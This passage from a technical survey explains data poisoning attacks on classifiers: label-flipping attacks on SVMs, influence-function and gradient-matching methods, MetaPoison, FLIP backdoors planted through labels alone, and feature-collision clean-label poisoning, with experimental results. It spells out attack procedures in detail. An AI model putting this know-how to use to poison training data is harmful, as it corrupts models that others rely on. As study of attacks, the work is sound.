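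| Data and kernel | No flips | Random | Nearest-first | Furthest-first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, linear | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Straight, RBF | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Parabolic, linear | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Parabolic, RBF | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

ALFA does the most damage in every row. Since furthest-first is essentially ALFA's first round, the difference between the last two columns indicates how much the later rounds add. With the RBF kernel on parabolic data, furthest-first adds 7.8 percentage points of error and ALFA adds 35.7. On the same data with a linear kernel, ALFA rotates the boundary by almost 90 degrees, but the SVM already misclassified nearly a quarter of the test points before the attack.

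The kernel alone doesn't explain when the later rounds help. On the straight pattern, furthest-first adds about 80% as much error as ALFA with the RBF kernel but less than 40% as much with the linear one, so it isn't simply better against linear machines than against others. Each row seems to come from a single plotted training set, though, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

Random flips have very little effect in the first two rows. Xiao and colleagues conclude that designing defences for random label noise may be too optimistic. They tested this on an SVM with a correction to its kernel matrix, a defence that Biggio and colleagues had proposed in 2011. The corrected SVM was robust to random noise, but ALFA still degraded its performance badly.

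This makes it hard to interpret general claims about whether SVMs are robust to label flips. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) reports an SVM whose accuracy hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels were flipped. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 5% of the labels on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, lowered a linear SVM's accuracy by 2.75 percentage points, five times the loss for a random forest (a vote among many decision trees). The number of classes matters as well as the choice of flips. With two classes, flipping 60% of the labels leaves most of them false, but with ten classes the true label can still be the most common one for each kind of input.

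### How many flips it takes to reach 50% error

The larger experiment used ten real datasets, with equal numbers of test examples from the two classes. Xiao and colleagues measured the share of training labels that each attack had to flip before the retrained SVM reached 50% test error, the level of random guessing. They averaged the results over 60 repetitions. With 300 training examples, the shares were:

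| Dataset | Furthest-first, linear | ALFA, linear | Furthest-first, RBF | ALFA, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | **26.7%** | 29.9% | 20.4% | **14.1%** |
| acoustic | 18.8% | **17.4%** | 13.7% | **7.8%** |
| connect-4 | **21.4%** | 25.2% | 12.3% | **6.8%** |
| covtype | 23.9% | **21.7%** | 7.3% | **3.9%** |
| dna | **42.6%** | 43.2% | 32.6% | **19.2%** |
| gisette | 35.6% | 35.6% | 29.0% | **19.3%** |
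| ijcnn1 | 19.7% | **17.6%** | 20.4% | **10.4%** |
| letter | **17.4%** | 19.1% | 14.2% | **11.9%** |
| seismic | 28.8% | **28.1%** | 16.4% | **9.6%** |
| satimage | 30.6% | **22.3%** | 30.3% | **23.3%** |

Against RBF machines, ALFA needs fewer flips than furthest-first on all ten datasets, and far fewer on most of them. On average, it needs to flip 12.6% of the labels, compared with 19.7% for furthest-first. It also does better in every comparison with 100 and 200 training examples.

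Against linear SVMs, furthest-first needs fewer flips on four datasets and ties on a fifth. The averages are almost equal, at 26.6% for furthest-first and 26.0% for ALFA, and without satimage furthest-first would be slightly ahead. Its wins don't look like chance, because it also wins on a9a, connect-4 and letter with 100 and 200 training examples. Later rounds of retraining sometimes made the attack less efficient here.

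When introducing ALFA, Xiao and colleagues write that choosing flips from the current classifier alone is ineffective, since any flip may change the classifier. They later write that ALFA needs fewer flips than the other strategies with both kernels. The RBF results support both statements, but the linear results contradict the second and greatly weaken the first. An attacker facing a linear SVM could train one clean model, choose flips by sorting the margins, and do about as well on average as with ALFA.

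The difference between the kernels fits the influence formula from the previous section, since distant examples can have much more influence on a linear boundary than on an RBF one. Xiao and colleagues attribute the greater vulnerability of RBF machines to their high-dimensional feature space, where examples are sparse and a single flip can change the boundary significantly.

Nearest-first was a poor attack by this measure. Against linear machines with 300 training examples, it needed to flip 72% of the labels on average, compared with 42% for random flips. It flips the most distant examples last, and their correct labels do the most to hold a linear machine's boundary in place. On dna with a linear kernel and 100 training examples, random flips even beat the two stronger attacks, furthest-first and ALFA, reaching 50% error after 43.4% of the labels were flipped.

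Some of the RBF SVMs may have been weak before the attack. On covtype with 100 training examples, randomly flipping 2.5% of the labels, or two or three examples, raised the error to 50%, so the classifier was probably close to guessing already. The experiment used the same regularization setting for every SVM instead of tuning it for each dataset, so the small budgets partly reflect the choice of victim.

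### When more than half the answers are wrong

The attack that needs the fewest flips to reach 50% error may not cause the highest error when allowed more flips. In the experiments with 200 training examples and up to 60 flips, furthest-first eventually pushed the RBF machine's error above 50% on a9a, connect-4 and letter, while error under ALFA stayed near 50%. On letter, for example, ALFA reached 50% first, after flipping 10.9% of the labels compared with 14.1% for furthest-first.

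Xiao and colleagues treat this as a weakness of furthest-first, because an error above 50% "regains the predictive power" of the SVM. On a two-class problem, the victim could reverse every prediction and turn 60% error into 40%. In the six-point example of the previous section, flipping $\pm4$ gave a test error of 100%, and reversing that classifier's predictions would make it perfect. By this standard, 50% error is the worst result for the victim, because the predictions then contain no usable information about the class.

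The argument requires the victim to know that the classifier is worse than guessing, and finding that out takes some correctly labelled data. A victim with such data would probably find the attack and discard the model. Without it, the victim keeps using the predictions as they are and makes more mistakes at 60% error than at 50%. A spam filter that gets most emails wrong is worse for its users than one that guesses, even though a statistician could extract more information from its predictions.

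The bilevel problem that ALFA approximates also doesn't cap the error at 50%, so an attack gains nothing by stopping at the level of guessing. Xiao and colleagues say that ALFA stays near 50% because it accounts for how the flips change the classifier, whereas furthest-first uses only the current classifier. That may explain the difference, but it doesn't make 50% the better result for an attacker who wants as many errors as possible.

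### Tuned victims and two more attacks

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues repeated the comparison with tuned SVMs. They used 500 training examples from each of five real datasets, four of which had appeared in the 2012 experiments. For each dataset and kernel, they chose the regularisation by cross-validation, which tests each setting on parts of the data held out from training. They chose the width of the RBF kernel the same way. The attacker still had perfect knowledge of the training data and the learner.

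This comparison includes a version of the 2011 heuristic, *alfa-tilt*, which keeps the candidate set that rotates the boundary most instead of the one with the highest test error. (The printed formula evidently contains an error, because it maximises the cosine of the angle between the boundaries, which would select the smallest rotation.) Another attack, *alfa-cr*, follows gradients through the SVM's solution, like the techniques in the next section.

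The strongest attack overall was *correlated clusters*, which searches for flips that are harmful together:

1. Start with several sets containing one random flip each.
2. For each set, try a random selection of single changes, retraining the SVM each time and counting its errors on the original training labels.
3. Make the most damaging change found so far, and add the result to the collection of sets.
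4. If a set exceeds the budget, reverse one of its flips, choosing the one that costs the attacker least.
5. Discard the worst set to keep the collection small, and repeat.

Unlike ALFA, this attack scores each set of flips by the retrained SVM's errors. It raised the error of RBF SVMs to almost 50% on dna and seismic, but needed much more computing time than the other attacks. ALFA and alfa-tilt did about as well on acoustic and ijcnn1.

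With 20% of the labels flipped, the four more elaborate attacks raised the error to almost 50%, while furthest-first, nearest-first and random flips barely raised it to 30%. Furthest-first no longer matched the best attacks overall, but it still did rather well against linear SVMs, so its success depended on the kernel even after tuning, as it had in 2012.

The RBF results also go against earlier theoretical work on robust statistics, which recommended kernels with bounded values, such as the RBF kernel, because they limit how far an extreme input can pull the boundary. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues point out that a label flipper can't create extreme inputs, so the bound gives no protection against label flips. A flexible boundary may even be easier to attack, because a few well-chosen flips can bend it. In one of their artificial examples with a parabolic boundary, the correlated-clusters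 attack raised an RBF machine's error from 2.5% to 21.75% by flipping 10% of the labels.

### The same objective for neural networks

Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, adapted ALFA's objective to classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks. Their attack, Falfa, uses labels 0 and 1. If the clean model gives example $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being in class 1, and the new model gives it $p_i'$, then for a fixed new model the attacker chooses tainted labels $y_i'$ to minimise

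$$\sum_i y_i'\left(\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} - \log\frac{p_i'}{1-p_i'}\right).$$

The term in brackets is the fall in the log-odds of class 1. The attack therefore flips the labels whose log-odds have fallen most between the two models, which is ALFA's rule with log-odds in place of hinge losses. Unlike ALFA, Falfa starts by flipping labels at random and training a network on them, so its first ranking already uses a retrained model and is not simply furthest-first.

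Chang and colleagues also wrote the linear program with one variable per label instead of ALFA's two, which they estimate makes each round about 5.6 times faster. Falfa needed fewer rounds as well, averaging about two compared with more than five for ALFA. On the slowest dataset, Falfa took 22 seconds and ALFA took 406. The gap was much smaller on another dataset, where they took 5.3 and 7.4 seconds.

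Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy over ten datasets by an average of 7.6 percentage points with Falfa, 7.4 with ALFA and about 1 with random flips. Falfa did much more damage than ALFA on some datasets and much less on others. On Yeast, for instance, Falfa lowered accuracy by 2.3 points and ALFA by 10.4. Chang and colleagues ran ALFA with an RBF machine and Falfa with a neural network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the flips were chosen. They also didn't include furthest-first, so we can't tell from the results how much Falfa gains by retraining the network between rounds.

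Chang and colleagues measured accuracy on the tainted training data, and their results help explain why such attacks are hard to notice. Random flips lowered training and test accuracy at a similar rate. Falfa and ALFA lowered test accuracy much more than training accuracy, as expected from an objective that includes low training loss after the attack. On Yeast, where clean test accuracy was only about 66%, training accuracy rose as the attacker flipped more labels. They suggest that once test accuracy is close to guessing, the attack can do little to lower it further and instead finds labels that are easier for the model to fit.

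## How attackers predict the retrained model

ALFA predicts the victim's response by training one new SVM per round. Other attacks range from training a new model for every candidate flip to taking a single derivative at the clean model. Simulating less of the training saves computation, but the prediction can fail in more ways. Several of these attacks alter images or add examples instead of flipping labels, but the attacker still has to predict how training on the poisoned data will change the model.

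### Training a new model for every candidate

The greedy attack of Paudice and colleagues simulates retraining in full. The attacker needs the training data, the victim's learning algorithm and a validation set. With 20% of the labels flipped, the attack multiplied a linear classifier's test error by 2.8 on a breast cancer dataset and by 6.0 on handwritten 1s and 7s. But choosing which 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels to flip would take about 49.5 million training runs, even if the attacker tried only one wrong label per image.

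Each run shows exactly what a set of flips does if the victim trains the same way. The prediction can still be wrong because the attacker keeps whichever flip does the most damage on the validation set, and some of that damage will be due to chance and won't carry over to the test set.

The attack also scores candidates by their loss instead of counting mistakes. In the six-point example, no single flip causes any test error, so a greedy attacker who counted mistakes would have no basis for choosing the first flip. The loss differs between flips, so the attacker can use it to rank them.

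### Differentiating the SVM's solution

For an SVM, the attacker can replace most of these training runs with calculus. Training sorts the examples into three groups:

- *Reserve* examples have a margin above 1 and a weight of zero.
- *Margin* examples have a margin of exactly 1 and a weight between zero and the upper limit.
- *Error* examples have a margin below 1 and a weight at the upper limit.

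If the training data changes very slightly and no example changes group, the margin examples must still have a margin of exactly 1, and the weighted labels must still add up to zero. Differentiating these conditions gives linear equations for how the weights and the offset change. There is one equation per margin example plus one for the offset, so solving them usually takes much less computation than retraining.

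In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used this derivative to predict the effect of adding a single example. They copied a training example, flipped its label, and then repeatedly moved its features in the direction that most increased the hinge loss on a validation set. After each small move, they updated the SVM to its new exact solution and recomputed the derivative.

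The attack was tested on three pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training examples and a linear SVM. In the runs shown, one added example raised the error from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. Each run started with a mislabelled copy of an existing example, so the first measurement shows the effect of random mislabelling alone, which was much smaller. The results varied a lot between random samples of training data, and the error was generally higher on the validation set than on the test set.

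The derivative is valid only until some example changes group, so Biggio and colleagues took many tiny steps. The search can stop at a local maximum. It also stops if the added example becomes a reserve example, because its weight and the gradient then fall to zero.

This last failure is more serious for label flips. The alfa-cr attack of Xiao, Biggio and colleagues treats each label as a number that can move gradually between the two classes. The attacker follows the gradient of the harm $V(z,y)$, solves the SVM again after every step, and periodically flips the labels that have moved most. But in the equations for the SVM's response, every term involving a reserve example's label is multiplied by that example's weight, which is zero. The predicted effect of changing that label is therefore zero.

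This is correct for a very small change in the label, but a complete flip can give the example a large weight after retraining. The gradient doesn't reflect this effect until other changes have moved the boundary close enough to give the example some weight. On artificial data, alfa-cr and the alfa-tilt attack, which favours reserve examples, both did more damage than ALFA when a straight line separated the classes, but not when the true boundary was a parabola.

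### Influence functions

The same idea works for any model with a smooth loss. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used it to trace a model's predictions back to its training examples. Suppose training gives example $i$ a small extra weight $\epsilon_i$. In the notation of *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), the trained parameters $\hat\theta$ respond at the rate

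$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon_i} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(x_i,y_i,\hat\theta), \qquad H = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \nabla^2_\theta L(x_j,y_j,\hat\theta).$$

The gradient of the example's loss gives the direction in which the example pushes the parameters. The *Hessian* matrix $H$ measures how steeply the total loss rises as the parameters move away from their optimum, and so how strongly the other examples counteract this push. Setting $\epsilon_i = -1/n$ approximates removing the example. For a label flip, the attacker removes the example with its old label and adds it with the new one.

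To predict the effect on a test loss, the attacker multiplies this response by the gradient of the test loss. Applying $H^{-1}$ to the test gradient takes the most computation, but the attacker does it only once. Each candidate flip then requires a gradient and a multiplication instead of a training run.

For least squares, the predicted effect of a label flip is exact, because $H$ doesn't depend on the labels or the parameters. The predicted effect of removing an example is approximate even for least squares, because the formula leaves out the change in $H$ when the example's contribution is removed. In the six-point example, the formula predicts that removing the point at 4 will raise the slope from 0.333 to 0.365, but it rises to 0.385.

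With other losses, flips become hard to predict too. Suppose the victim in the six-point example uses the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-ywx})$, summed over the training points, with a penalty of $w^2/2$. The clean slope is then 1.06. Here are the slopes that the influence formula predicts after two flips, along with the true ones:

| Flipped labels | Predicted slope | Retrained slope | Predicted test error | Actual test error |
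|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pm1$ | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0% | 0% |
| $\pm2$ | −0.48 | 0.28 | 100% | 0% |
| $\pm4$ | −2.02 | −0.09 | 100% | 100% |

For the flips at $\pm2$, the formula predicts complete success, but the attack fails completely. The clean model is confident about most of its training points, and the logistic loss has little curvature there. The total curvature is 2.6 at the clean slope but 11.5 at a slope of zero. The formula uses 2.6 throughout, so it greatly overestimates how far the slope will move. It still ranks the three pairs correctly, which may be all the attacker needs when choosing flips, but it is a poor measure of the damage.

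Neural networks add further sources of error. Training may stop before reaching a minimum, $H$ may have no inverse, and a network retrained from a new random start may end up with very different weights. A 2021 paper by Basu, Pope and Feizi is titled *Influence functions in deep learning are fragile*. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) separates the error into several parts. It argues that, for neural networks, influence functions match retraining less closely than they match an update that removes one example while keeping the network near its old weights and its old predictions on the other data. If so, they should be more accurate when the victim briefly updates its old model than when it retrains from scratch.

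### Matching one step of training

An attacker can also use a frozen network to predict which way the next training step will move the weights. Each step moves them against the gradient of the loss on some training examples. In *gradient matching*, the attacker finds the gradient that would push the network towards the desired mistake, then alters the poisoned examples until their gradient points in nearly the same direction.

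Geiping and colleagues introduced this approach in *Witches' Brew* to change a model's predictions on chosen test images. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, describe it as an attack with a fixed model, because the attacker computes both gradients at the clean weights. It still differs from maximising the frozen score, because the attacker predicts how the poisoned data will change the model.

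The gradients may stop matching once the weights change, so *Sleeper Agent*, a later attack, periodically retrains the surrogate on the current poisoned data and matches the gradients again at the new weights.

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, applied a related idea to label flips. Their attack, FLIP, plants a backdoor with false labels alone, so the victim's training images never contain the trigger pattern. The attacker prepares the labels in three stages:

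1. Train an *expert* network on images that do contain the pattern, labelled with the attacker's class, and record its weights along the way.
2. From a recorded set of weights $\theta_k$, compare two possible training steps. One uses the expert's poisoned images and leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. The other uses clean images with adjustable labels and leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. Adjust the labels to bring the two results closer together, and repeat from other recorded weights.
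3. Flip the labels for which the adjusted values most strongly favour a wrong class.

The quantity to minimise in the second stage is

$$\frac{\|\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\|^2}.$$

If this mismatch were zero at every step, a victim that started from the expert's initial weights and trained on the adjusted labels would reproduce the expert exactly. In practice the match is imperfect, so the victim's weights drift from the expert's path, and rounding the labels to complete flips adds further error. The attacker only has to differentiate through one training step at a time, which keeps the computation manageable.

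On CIFAR-10, flipping 1,000 training labels (2%) made a standard image network assign the attacker's class to 99.4% of test images that carried a faint wave pattern. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. When the pattern was three altered pixels instead, the attack succeeded on 21.2% of images with the same number of flips.

Jha and colleagues also varied how long they trained the experts. The attack was weak when it used only the expert's random initial weights, and strongest when the expert had trained for one pass through the data. Longer training made the attack somewhat weaker, because the expert's path then predicted the victim's less accurately.

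FLIP didn't depend much on knowing the victim's starting weights or the order of its data. Using one expert instead of 50 hardly weakened it, and label flips chosen with one network design often worked on another. The attack depended more on how much of the victim's training data the attacker knew. Jha and colleagues suggest that the chosen labels work because of a feature of the data, not the details of one training run.

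### Unrolling a few steps

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, simulate two training steps before each change to the poison. Their attacker slightly alters the pixels of some training images, whose labels stay correct, so that the victim misclassifies one chosen test image. Write $\theta_0$ for a surrogate's current weights, $X$ for the training images, $P$ for the altered ones among them, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for step sizes. Each update to the poison runs as follows:

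$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(X;\theta_0),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(X;\theta_1),$$

$$P \leftarrow P-\beta\,\nabla_P L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2).$$

The adversarial loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the network assigns the attacker's label to the chosen test image. Since $\theta_2$ depends on the altered images through both training steps, the attacker can differentiate the loss back through those steps, which is called *unrolling* the training.

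Two steps cover very little of a normal training run, as the six-point example with least squares shows. Suppose the attacker flips $\pm4$ and the victim continues from its clean slope, with each gradient step closing 21% of the remaining distance to the new optimum. After two steps the slope has fallen from 0.33 to 0.19 and the test error is still 0%. The slope becomes negative only at the ninth step, when the test error jumps to 100%. Here a two-step simulation predicts the right direction of change but greatly underestimates the damage, the opposite of the influence formula's error with the logistic loss.

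Huang and colleagues give several reasons for stopping at two steps. They cite a proof that, under mild conditions, the error in the gradient shrinks exponentially as the number of unrolled steps grows, so the first few steps capture most of the gradient. Numerical errors also accumulate over longer calculations. And the attacker doesn't know the victim's random starting weights or data order, so an accurate simulation of one run may not help much against another.

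MetaPoison reports that poison crafted on a single surrogate network worked on that network's weights at that stage of training but failed to steer newly initialised networks. The attack therefore uses 24 surrogates at different stages of training. For each update to the poison, the attacker simulates two training steps from every surrogate and averages the results. Each surrogate then trains for one more pass on clean data. When a surrogate reaches the end of its training schedule, the attacker replaces its weights with new random ones.

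Crafting 500 images over 60 updates took about six hours on one graphics processor. The researchers then trained new victims from scratch, using six random starts for each of ten target images. With 1% of the training images altered, 40% to 90% of attacks succeeded, depending on the network design and the classes involved. Poison crafted on one design also worked on others, but not always equally well. For example, images crafted on ResNet20 succeeded much more often against VGG13 than images crafted on VGG13 did against ResNet20. On a commercial Google service that hid its training method entirely, more than 15% of attacks succeeded with 0.5% of the images altered.

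### Letting the surrogate keep training

MetaPoison's surrogates always train on clean data between updates to the poison. Lu and colleagues instead let the surrogate train on the poisoned data while the attacker is still changing it. Their aim is to lower the victim's overall accuracy by adding altered images with correct labels. With $f$ for the victim's training loss, $\ell$ for the loss on clean validation data, $w$ for the surrogate's weights and $x$ for the poison, they follow the *total gradient*

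$$D_x\ell = -\nabla_{wx}f\,\big(\nabla_{ww}f\big)^{-1}\nabla_w\ell.$$

The attacker uses the influence formula, adapted to changes in an example's features, to predict how a small change in the poison would affect the optimal weights and, through them, the validation loss. The attacker applies the formula at the surrogate's current weights, which change as the surrogate trains on the poison. A separate network generates all the poisoned images together, so the running time doesn't grow with the poisoning budget.

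Lu and colleagues varied how many steps the attacker and the surrogate took in each round. In every case they then trained the victim from scratch on handwritten digits, with added images equal to 3% of the training set. Here is how much accuracy each victim lost, in percentage points:

| Attacker steps per round | Surrogate steps per round | Logistic regression | Three-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
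| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.38 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 20 | 2.79 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 1 | 3.06 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.57 | 1.19 |

The attack had almost no effect when the surrogate's weights stayed frozen, even though the total gradient computed at those weights includes a prediction of how they will respond. That prediction became useful only once the surrogate's weights changed and the attacker could recompute it.

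The other rows don't show a steady benefit from simulating more training. With 20 attacker steps per round, the attack was weaker when the surrogate took 20 steps than when it took one. The best setting needed ten times the computation of the setting with one attacker step and 20 surrogate steps. In another test, computing each surrogate update from the clean weights instead of the current ones reduced the accuracy loss from 2.79 to 2.41 points for logistic regression and from 1.50 to 1.27 points for the three-layer network.

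Poison can do little damage if the attacker crafts it against the wrong surrogate. Poison crafted against logistic regression lowered that model's score by 2.79 points but lowered the three-layer network's by only 0.12. Poison crafted against a convolutional network, a more complex image classifier, worked on all three kinds of victim. It lowered logistic regression's score by 3.22 points, more than the poison crafted for logistic regression did.

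### Differentiating a whole training run

Instead of relying on short simulations, an attacker could in principle differentiate through the victim's entire training run. Researchers had done this for small models by 2015. Huang and colleagues estimated that it would require unrolling about 100,000 steps in their setting, and they considered the full problem intractable for deep networks.

That judgement dates from 2020. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues introduced an efficient way to compute gradients through complete training runs at a much larger scale. They also adjusted the training procedure to make its outcome respond more smoothly to small changes, because gradients are of little use when a tiny change in the data can alter the outcome unpredictably. They report that their poisoning attack lowered accuracy about ten times as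 much as earlier attacks did.

A gradient computed through a whole training run accounts for every step, but only for one starting point and one data order. An attacker who doesn't control the victim's training would therefore still need poison that works across many different runs, which is why MetaPoison used 24 surrogate models. The gradient also describes only the effects of small changes, so an attacker who flips labels would still have to convert gradual label changes into complete flips.

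### Solving the problem with repeated fixed-classifier attacks

An attacker can also predict retraining without differentiating the training process. Steinhardt and colleagues show that a series of fixed-classifier attacks is enough if the learner updates after each one. Their attacker again adds points that pass the defender's outlier filter, up to a share $\epsilon$ of the clean data. In each round, the attacker finds the permitted point with the highest loss under the current model and adds it to the poisoned set. The learner then takes a training step on the clean data and that point.

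To see why this works, write $C(\theta)$ for the average loss on the clean data and $\ell(\theta;p)$ for the loss on a point $p$. Let $M$ be the lowest value that any model can guarantee for $C(\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(\theta;p)$ when the attacker chooses the worst permitted $p$. In round $t$, the attacker chooses the worst point $p_t$ for the current model $\theta_t$, so

$$C(\theta_t)+\epsilon\,\ell(\theta_t;p_t)\ge M.$$

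The learner's *regret* $R$ is the amount by which its total loss over $T$ rounds exceeds that of the best single model in hindsight. But the best single model in hindsight is simply the one that the victim would get by training on the clean data and all the collected points. Its loss therefore satisfies

$$\min_\theta\Big[C(\theta)+\frac{\epsilon}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(\theta;p_t)\Big]\;\ge\; M-\frac{R}{T}.$$

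By the max-min inequality, no attack can push this retrained loss above $M$. The collected points are therefore within $R/T$ of the strongest possible attack in training loss. For a convex loss, ordinary gradient steps can make $R/T$ as small as desired, given enough rounds. The attacker never simulates retraining, because the learner's updates take its place.

The six-point example, with its budget of two flips, shows how the procedure works on labels. Suppose the victim refits its least-squares line after each round to the labels from all rounds so far. In the first round, the attacker faces the clean line and flips the labels at $\pm4$, and the slope becomes negative. Flipping correct labels would now lower the loss, so the attacker flips nothing in the second round, and the slope becomes positive again. The attacker then flips the labels at $\pm4$ in each of the next six rounds, and after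 the eighth round the slope is exactly zero.

By then the attacker has flipped $\pm4$ in seven of eight rounds, an average of 1.75 flips per round. The best line for this mixture of labels has a loss of 6, the value at which the attacker's and the victim's guarantees are equal when fractional flips are allowed. The series converges to the correct value, although each round on its own overstates the damage. The first round's attack, for example, had a frozen score of 12.

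This simplification, in which the attacker maximises the same loss that the victim minimises, gives the right answer for training loss but not for test error. When Lu and colleagues tested it in their framework, the attack lowered logistic regression's accuracy by only 0.02 points and raised the accuracy of two neural networks by 0.03 and 0.42 points.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang later proposed a way to avoid this. As Lu and colleagues describe it, the attacker first picks a damaged target model, usually by flipping many more labels than the real budget allows. The attacker then looks for points with a high loss under the current model but a low loss under the target, so that the victim can fit them by moving towards the target. This method takes test error into account again, but the target limits how much damage the attack can do, and it may not be the most harmful model the attacker could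 reach.

### Linear models may not need any of this

Cinà and colleagues argue in *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021) that attackers don't need to solve the full bilevel problem to poison linear classifiers. They propose a heuristic that needs much less computation and report that it does about as much damage as bilevel attacks, and sometimes more. This agrees with the earlier results on linear SVMs, where furthest-first needed about as many flips as ALFA on average.

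Lu and colleagues' comparison also gives the argument some support. It covers several attacks on handwritten digits, again with a budget of 3%. "Min-max" is the attack of Steinhardt and colleagues, and "improved min-max" adds the target model. The *back-gradient* attack unrolls training and optimises one point at a time. The label flips follow a fixed rule and involve no optimisation. Each entry shows the accuracy lost in percentage points and the time needed to craft the attack:

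| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule label flips | 1.52 (0 h) | 0.05 (0 h) | 0.01 (0 h) |
| Min-max | 2.55 (0.7 h) | −0.03 (13 h) | −0.42 (63 h) |
| Improved min-max | 2.79 (19 h) | 0.22 (73 h) | 0.06 (246 h) |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 (27 h) | 0.37 (239 h) | 0.09 (2,153 h) |
| Total gradient | 2.79 (1.1 h) | 1.50 (15 h) | 1.11 (75 h) |

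Against logistic regression, the min-max attack did as much damage in 42 minutes as the back-gradient attack did in 27 hours. The label flips, which took no time to compute, did more than half as much damage as the best attack. The same min-max method had barely any effect in Lu and colleagues' own framework, so its success may depend on how the attacker searches.

Neither low-compute attack did appreciable damage to the neural networks, but compute-intensive simulation did not guarantee success there either. The back-gradient attack took about 90 days of computing and lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 points. Only the total-gradient attack lowered either network's accuracy by more than half a point, and even its effect was smaller than the 3% budget.

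## Retraining the last layer or the whole network

A neural network's retraining is hard to anticipate largely because every layer can change. A victim who freezes a downloaded feature extractor and trains only a new last layer rules out most of that change. With $\phi(x)$ for the list of features that the extractor computes from an image $x$, the victim's score is

$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x) + b,$$

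and training changes only $w$ and $b$. This victim is a linear classifier that takes features as inputs instead of pixels. Its training problem is convex for the usual losses, so the starting weights and the order of the data matter much less than for a whole network. An attacker with a copy of the extractor also knows exactly which features each training image will have after retraining, because they are the features it has now.

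### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues built an attack on this in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018). The attacker chooses a target image $t$ from the test set, say an airplane, and a *base* image $b$ from the class that the target should end up in, say a frog. The attacker then searches for a poison image

$$p = \arg\min_x\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|^2.$$

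The first term pulls the poison's features towards the airplane's, while the second keeps the poison's pixels close to the frog's. The search alternates between a gradient step on the first term and a step back towards the base image. The result is a *feature collision*, an image that looks like a frog to a person but has nearly the same features as the airplane.

The attacker never changes a label, since anyone who inspects the poisoned image will correctly call it a frog. But in feature space, the poison is almost a copy of the target airplane, labelled as a frog. An attacker who controlled the labels could add the airplane with that label, but a human checker would notice the error. People are much worse at spotting altered images. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons with altered features and correct labels.

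### Why one image can rotate the boundary

Suppose the extractor computes only two features, and a positive score means "frog". The clean training set has a frog at $(1,0)$ and an airplane at $(-1,0)$. The smallest weights that give them scores of 1 and $-1$ are $w=(1,0)$, with no offset. The target is an airplane at $(-1,2)$, which also scores $-1$.

The attacker adds one poison at $(-1,2)$, labelled as a frog. To give it a score of 1 without changing the other two scores, the victim needs $w=(1,1)$. The boundary rotates by 45 degrees. Both clean examples keep their old scores, but the target now scores 1 and is classified as a frog.

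The same thing can happen with thousands of features. Let $r$ be the part of the poison's feature vector that is perpendicular to the feature vectors of all the other training images. Adding $c\,r$ to the weights changes the poison's score by $c\,\|r\|^2$ and changes no other training image's score. So if $r$ isn't zero, the victim can fit the poison without fitting the other images any worse. The target has almost the same features as the poison, so its score changes by almost the same amount.

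The collision can be approximate. The scores of the poison and the target differ by at most $\|w\|\,\|\phi(p)-\phi(t)\|$, so if the victim fits the poison with a margin larger than this, the target ends up on the same side of the boundary.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, an image network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. They froze everything except the last layer and trained that layer from random weights to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different test image as the target and a single poison in the training set. Every attack succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong class. Accuracy on the test set fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. An earlier attack by Koh and Liang, based on influence functions, succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

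The poison rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average. Most of the rotation happened during the first pass through the data, so the attack might work even on a victim that trains briefly or with badly chosen settings.

Shafahi and colleagues warn against expecting 100% success in general. Their last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 training images, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. With many more images than features, $r$ would usually be zero, and the victim would have to trade the poison's score against those of other images. Adding a third class, cats, raised the number of clean images to 2,700, but each class had its own 2,048 weights, and all 100 attacks still succeeded.

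### When the features move

A victim who retrains every layer has another way to fit the poison. In the two-feature example, suppose the extractor computes the first feature as $u-2s$, where $u$ describes the visible object and $s$ is the strength of a faint pixel pattern. The target has $u=-1$ and no pattern. To make the poison, the attacker adds the pattern at strength 1 to a frog with $u=1$. Its first feature becomes $1-2=-1$, so it collides with the target.

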